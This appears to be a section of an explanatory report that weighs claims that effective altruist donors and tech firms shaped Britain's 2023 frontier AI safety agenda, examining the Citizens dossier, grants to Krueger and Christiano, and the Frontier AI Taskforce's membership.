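Former ministers then had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments before they took a job. The committee warned that people might reasonably see the posts as giving the companies unfair access to and influence over the British government. It advised Sunak not to use confidential information from his time in office. It also advised him not to lobby the government for either company, or advise them on bids for government contracts, until July 2026, two years after he left office. Sunak said that he would advise on strategy and world events but not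 on British policy, and would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a numeracy charity he had founded with his wife. The committee could not punish anyone who ignored its advice, and the government abolished it the same month it gave this advice.

Some critics thought Rishi Sunak's later appointments at Microsoft and Anthropic confirmed what they had suspected in 2023. But the appointments are good evidence of his motive only if the companies would have been unlikely to hire him had he not been trying to please them. Technology companies often hire former politicians for their contacts and knowledge of government. Microsoft and Anthropic would have had good reason to want a former prime minister with a special interest in AI even if he had chosen his policy because he believed in it. Nobody has produced evidence that either company discussed a job with him while he was in office.

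Wei and colleagues count movement between government and industry among the routes to capture, because the hope of a future job can influence a minister even if nobody mentions it. A minister who expects to work for technology companies has a reason to avoid offending any of them. But that reason would apply equally to a minister who ignored the risk of extinction and promoted AI enthusiastically, so it cannot explain why Sunak chose to warn about that risk.

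## The charge that effective altruists shaped the agenda

Some of the ministers' advisers worked for universities and non-profits with no AI products to sell, so commercial motives could not explain all the advice they gave. Critics blamed effective altruism instead. The Citizens, the group behind the "People's Summit", made the charge in most detail in a dossier on members of the Frontier AI Taskforce. Byline Times published a shorter version, *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), two days before the summit.

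The Citizens named "several adherents" of effective altruism in and around the taskforce. The group argued that their influence, combined with that of big technology companies, explained why the summit would discuss a far-off apocalypse instead of present harms.

### Why some effective altruists put AI first

Effective altruism began with a group of philosophers and donors in Oxford around 2010. Its followers compare causes by how many people a problem affects, how much a donation could do about it, and how few others are working on it. On this basis, many of them chose to support malaria nets and other cheap health measures in poor countries, while others turned to AI because an AI catastrophe could kill everyone and very few people were trying to prevent one.

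Byline Times described effective altruism as centred on "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Its followers also recommend other careers. The two people the dossier linked most closely to the movement, Paul Christiano and David Krueger, were AI researchers.

Some effective altruists are also longtermists, who think the far future should strongly influence what we do now. In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom cautiously estimated that 10 million billion (10^16) people could live on Earth in the future. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average (10^16 × 10^-8). Critics object that nobody can measure such a small change in risk, and that such calculations could justify neglecting almost any suffering today.

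A person can worry about extinction without accepting longtermism. If AI had a one in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, the expected toll would be 8 million deaths, before counting anyone yet to be born. In public, Sunak and Hogarth argued mainly from the risks of cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control in the coming years. Objections to longtermism therefore do not apply to most of the government's stated reasons.

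The movement's poor reputation in 2023 was also due to its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried. He had run the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed the year before, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud on 2 November, the day the Bletchley summit closed. Byline Times pointed out that his fund had given $5 million to Ought, a non-profit with Christiano on its board. The donation was a fair reason to ask what had become of the money, but the fraud has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

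### Membership, money, belief and coordination

A person with a "tie" to effective altruism may belong to the movement, take money from its donors, share its worries about AI, or work with other members to steer government policy.

Worrying about extinction from AI, being an effective altruist and taking the movement's money often do not go together. Geoffrey Hinton has the worry but is not known as an effective altruist. Organisations can also take the money without sharing the worry. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which The Citizens counted among the movement's funders, mostly distributes the wealth of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2024 it gave $75,000 to ACM FAccT, a conference where many researchers present their work on biased algorithms, but that grant does not show that the conference's speakers fear extinction.

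The claim of coordination is the most serious of the four and needs its own evidence, such as messages in which advisers and donors agreed what to tell ministers. The Citizens did not produce any such evidence.

### Paul Christiano and OpenAI

Christiano had led a team at OpenAI that worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. According to The Citizens, he was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grant-maker, when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. At the time, he was working for OpenAI and sharing a house with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships on its own page, and the dossier links to the disclosure.

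The 2017 grant raises doubts about how impartially Open Philanthropy chose whom to fund. The more pressing question for the British government was whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, whose models the taskforce wanted to test. The Citizens put this question to DSIT, which did not answer.

The dossier called Christiano an "integral part" of the taskforce. The Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report listed him as one of seven initial members of its advisory board, so he was not on the staff. The same report announced a partnership with ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models at the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit Christiano had co-founded. The taskforce said all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but gave no details of how it was handling Christiano's.

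### David Krueger's $2.3 million

Byline Times reported that Krueger, who ran a research group at Cambridge, had "personally received" about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. The total comes from five grants in the dossier, which does not use the word "personally". The funders' records show that the money supported research.

The Long-Term Future Fund's report *May 2021* (2021) describes a grant for computing and researchers' salaries at Krueger's new laboratory. Open Philanthropy funded his research through a grant to the university and later gave $140,050 to a charity that collaborated with him. The table compares these records with the dossier.

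| Funder | Amount in the dossier | Amount in the funder's records |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $880,000 | $1,000,000, of which up to $120,000 was due to the Long-Term Future Fund |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | $250,000 | $250,000 over four years |
| Open Philanthropy, through a charity | Not listed | $140,050 |

The $880,000 is probably the $1 million grant minus the $120,000 repayment. If so, the first three grants brought Krueger's group about $1.33 million. The dossier also lists, without sources, $10,000 from the EA Foundation Fund and $1 million from Open Philanthropy. That $1 million matches neither of the Open Philanthropy grants in the table. The Citizens may have counted the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $1 million a second time under the wrong name, or it may have known of another grant.

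Even the smaller sum is a lot of money for a new laboratory, and Krueger's career benefited from it. But a grant that pays for students and computers gives its holder a weaker motive than the same amount paid to him personally.

His official role was also modest. The taskforce announced that he would work with it while it planned its research before the summit. The Citizens called him and Christiano the taskforce's two expert researchers, but the progress report listed Christiano as a member of the advisory board and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as research director.

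### From ties to policy

To show that effective altruists set the agenda, critics need four premises:

1. The government's advisers had ties to the movement.
2. Those ties shaped their advice.
3. Their advice shaped policy.
4. The government shut out people with other views.

The first premise is true, and the dossier understated it. The Frontier AI Taskforce reported having 11 partner organisations by 30 October. At least five of them are listed among the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants for 2022 and 2023: ARC Evals ($3.2 million), Redwood Research ($2.4 million), the Center for AI Safety ($0.9 million), Apollo Research ($0.6 million) and the Collective Intelligence Project ($0.3 million). The Center for AI Safety had also organised the extinction statement that Sunak quoted.

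There is less support for the second premise. Krueger wrote in his Future of Life Institute profile, *David Krueger*, that he entered the field because he worried about the effects of advanced AI, particularly existential risk. The Long-Term Future Fund chose him partly for his earlier safety research, so his beliefs seem to have attracted the funding rather than resulted from it.

Donors can influence a field without changing anybody's mind, by choosing whose work to fund. The Long-Term Future Fund was open about wanting to influence AI safety. The manager who assessed Krueger's grant hoped that new academic laboratories would train more safety researchers and change how senior scientists thought. He also wrote that effective altruism had influenced a large fraction of the people working on AI safety. He considered this a weakness because it meant the field had failed to attract talented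 researchers from elsewhere.

When Hogarth needed safety researchers quickly in the summer of 2023, many of the people available had worked in places that effective altruist donors funded. This explains the taskforce's many ties to the movement without assuming a secret plan.

The timing counts against the third premise. The government announced the advisory board and Krueger's role on 7 September, after Sunak had taken up extinction risk and called the summit, and after officials had published the summit's objectives. Christiano and Krueger could have advised officials informally before then, but The Citizens gave no evidence that they did.

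Donors had also been paying for policy work in Britain. Between 2021 and 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded about $3.6 million to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank concerned with extreme risks. In 2021 the fund also gave $171,000 to a parliamentary group for future generations. These grants are better evidence of an effort to influence policy than a grant for a laboratory's computers. But the work they funded is ordinary, lawful lobbying of a kind that unions and rights groups do, and the size of a grant does not show that ministers listened.

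Outside experts probably had more influence over what the government tested. ARC Evals tested AI models for self-replication before the AI Safety Institute did. A few people could have great influence in a department with so little expertise. Hogarth credited one doctoral student, Nitarshan Rajkumar, with having "materially influenced" much of Britain's work on frontier safety. The dossier does not mention Rajkumar.

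### Who else advised the taskforce

The fourth premise depends on who was missing. The advisory board's seven initial members were:

- Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist.
- Paul Christiano.
- Anne Keast-Butler, director of the intelligence agency GCHQ.
- Matt Collins, deputy national security adviser.
- Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security.
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.
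- Matt Clifford, the vice-chair.

The dossier identified only one of the seven, Christiano, as an effective altruist. Three were security officials, and their presence suggests another explanation for the taskforce's priorities. If a government asks its security services about the dangers of AI, they will warn of cyber attacks and biological weapons, even without any influence from effective altruists.

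Hogarth's evidence to the Lords in September 2023 fits this explanation. Baroness Harding told him that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and that he seemed to be building a team from a single discipline. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, he promised more appointments and asked for patience because the taskforce was only 11 weeks old. He cited Stokes-Lampard as a different point of view, saying she could speak about patients diagnosing themselves with ChatGPT. He defended putting national security first as a "sequencing challenge", and said he had learned from startups that a team that tries to do everything at once achieves nothing.

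This is a good defence of the order of work but a weaker defence of the board's membership, because a team can study biological weapons first and still easily include an ethicist among its advisers.

The taskforce did recruit more widely below board level. In October it hired Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's work on ethics and accountability in machine learning, to help evaluate AI's effects on society. It also worked with the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits on a project led by Heidy Khlaaf, who later became chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, one of the summit's leading critics. But Jade Leung, who joined from OpenAI at the same time as Chowdhury, had earlier worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

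Eight outside experts also commented on the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), its discussion paper for the summit. They included Christiano and Bengio, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has long argued that people exaggerate what AI can do. The paper covered bias, lost jobs and the market power of a few companies, and acknowledged that some experts thought the risks were overstated. But the government chose to concentrate on evidence for the risks, and the reviewers had no say over the final text.

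Ministers did not exclude technical experts who doubted the danger. They gave far less room to workers and rights groups, but effective altruism is not needed to explain that. The prime minister wanted a small meeting about security, which gave him his own reasons to leave them out.

### Would similar ties discredit advice on tobacco?

Suppose ministers appoint an adviser on smoking whose laboratory depends on money from a cancer charity. She entered medicine because her father died of lung cancer, and she belongs to a campaign for stricter rules on cigarettes. Few people would dismiss her advice for those reasons. The charity makes no profit from the rules, and it funded her because she already cared about the subject. A grant from a tobacco company would be much more worrying, because the company would make money if she advised weaker rules.

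Krueger's position is closer to that of a researcher funded by a cancer charity than to that of a scientist paid by a tobacco company. The comparison is imperfect because Tallinn, whose fortune paid for the largest confirmed grant to Krueger's group, also invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. A cancer charity whose main donor owned shares in cigarette companies would face awkward questions. But Tallinn's investments would do well if companies could sell powerful AI freely, so he has no simple financial reason to fund warnings about it.

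Doctors can check an adviser's claims about smoking against decades of records on smokers. Ministers had no such records for extinction by AI, so they had to rely more on their advisers' judgement, and the advisers' connections mattered more.

An expert on smoking would be a poor choice to decide alone how to divide the health budget between smoking and mental illness. Similarly, a researcher who has spent his career on AI catastrophe may be the best person to design a test for that risk, but not to decide whether work on it deserves more money than work on biased welfare software.

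### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. If an AI model helps an untrained person plan a virology experiment, it does so no matter who paid for the test. The right response to the dossier's strongest evidence would be to have people with no connection to the movement repeat the tests, not to assume the results are wrong.

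The origin of a claim matters more when listeners cannot check it, because they must decide whom to trust. It also affects how much weight to give to agreement. In a field of 100 AI researchers, 20 might fear extinction. If a donor funds ten of those 20 and a minister consults only those ten, he will hear that all ten are worried but learn nothing about the other 90. If he treats their answers as ten independent opinions, he will think the field is far more united than it is.

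The remedy is to ask people whom the donors did not choose, such as Hinton. Bengio is a less clear example, because his institute in Montreal had received a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which Krueger had helped to find, according to The Citizens. The dossier also criticised the institute for taking about $10 million from Google since 2016. But Bengio's donors did not dictate his views, since in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which would have held back Google's work.

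In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a broader group of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human control, at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. AI Impacts had received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and people who worry about these risks may have been more willing to reply. But the fund did not choose the respondents, and most of them had no obvious connection to effective altruism.

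### Gebru and Torres's critique

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, object to the ideas themselves. In their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL bundle*, they group effective altruism and longtermism with five other movements, including transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology. Their argument has three main parts:

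- The movements share people, donors and a hope of technological utopia, and part of this tradition descends from twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to breed "better" humans.
- This hope drives the race to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do almost anything a person can. People who fear such a system and people who want to build it quickly share the same vision of the future.
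- Engineers cannot test a system for safety if it has no defined purpose, and the attempt to build one already exploits workers and concentrates power. Developers should make systems for specific tasks instead.

OpenAI's history gives some support to the second part. Open Philanthropy worried about dangerous AI, yet it helped to build the technology by giving $30 million to OpenAI, which later started the commercial race with ChatGPT.

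The first part is much weaker as an argument about British policy. The eugenic beliefs of some early transhumanists have no bearing on whether a model would help somebody make a pathogen. The argument also treats seven movements as one, although some of their followers want faster progress in AI and others want governments to stop it. Keast-Butler and Collins could worry about cyber attacks whether or not they hoped for a technological utopia.

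The point about testing is the most useful to a government because it does not depend on ideology. If nobody can show that a general-purpose system is safe, ministers have a reason to restrict it, whether they fear extinction or biased decisions. Following that reasoning would have led to tougher rules on frontier AI than Sunak was willing to consider. Hogarth wanted to keep the most ambitious systems inside a highly secure facility, and Gebru and Torres are closer to him on this question than their criticism of the safety movement might suggest.

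### The movement and AI policy since 2023

By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Leung had become chief technology officer, and the research directors were Gal, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving and Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield. Keast-Butler, Collins and Bengio remained on the advisory board.

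A similar charge later became prominent in the United States. Fortune (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, was attacking effective altruists and their donors as a "doomer industrial complex". The Citizens had accused the movement of distracting governments from regulating present harms, whereas Sacks wanted less regulation. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune that much of the organisation's work promoted scientific progress, and that leaders "across the political spectrum" agreed that AI posed unprecedented risks.

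The AI Now Institute has continued to argue that talk of existential risk often distracted from holding companies to account. It cites a 2023 Politico article about the influence of Silicon Valley "doomers" on Sunak, so it adds little to the evidence about Britain that critics had at the time.

Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, describes a "sharp turn" in British policy after the country had led on AI safety. Two of the priorities that ministers gave the renamed AI Security Institute in February 2025, fraud and child sexual abuse, were never among effective altruism's main causes. But in July 2025, under Labour, the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which the movement's donors had supported for years.
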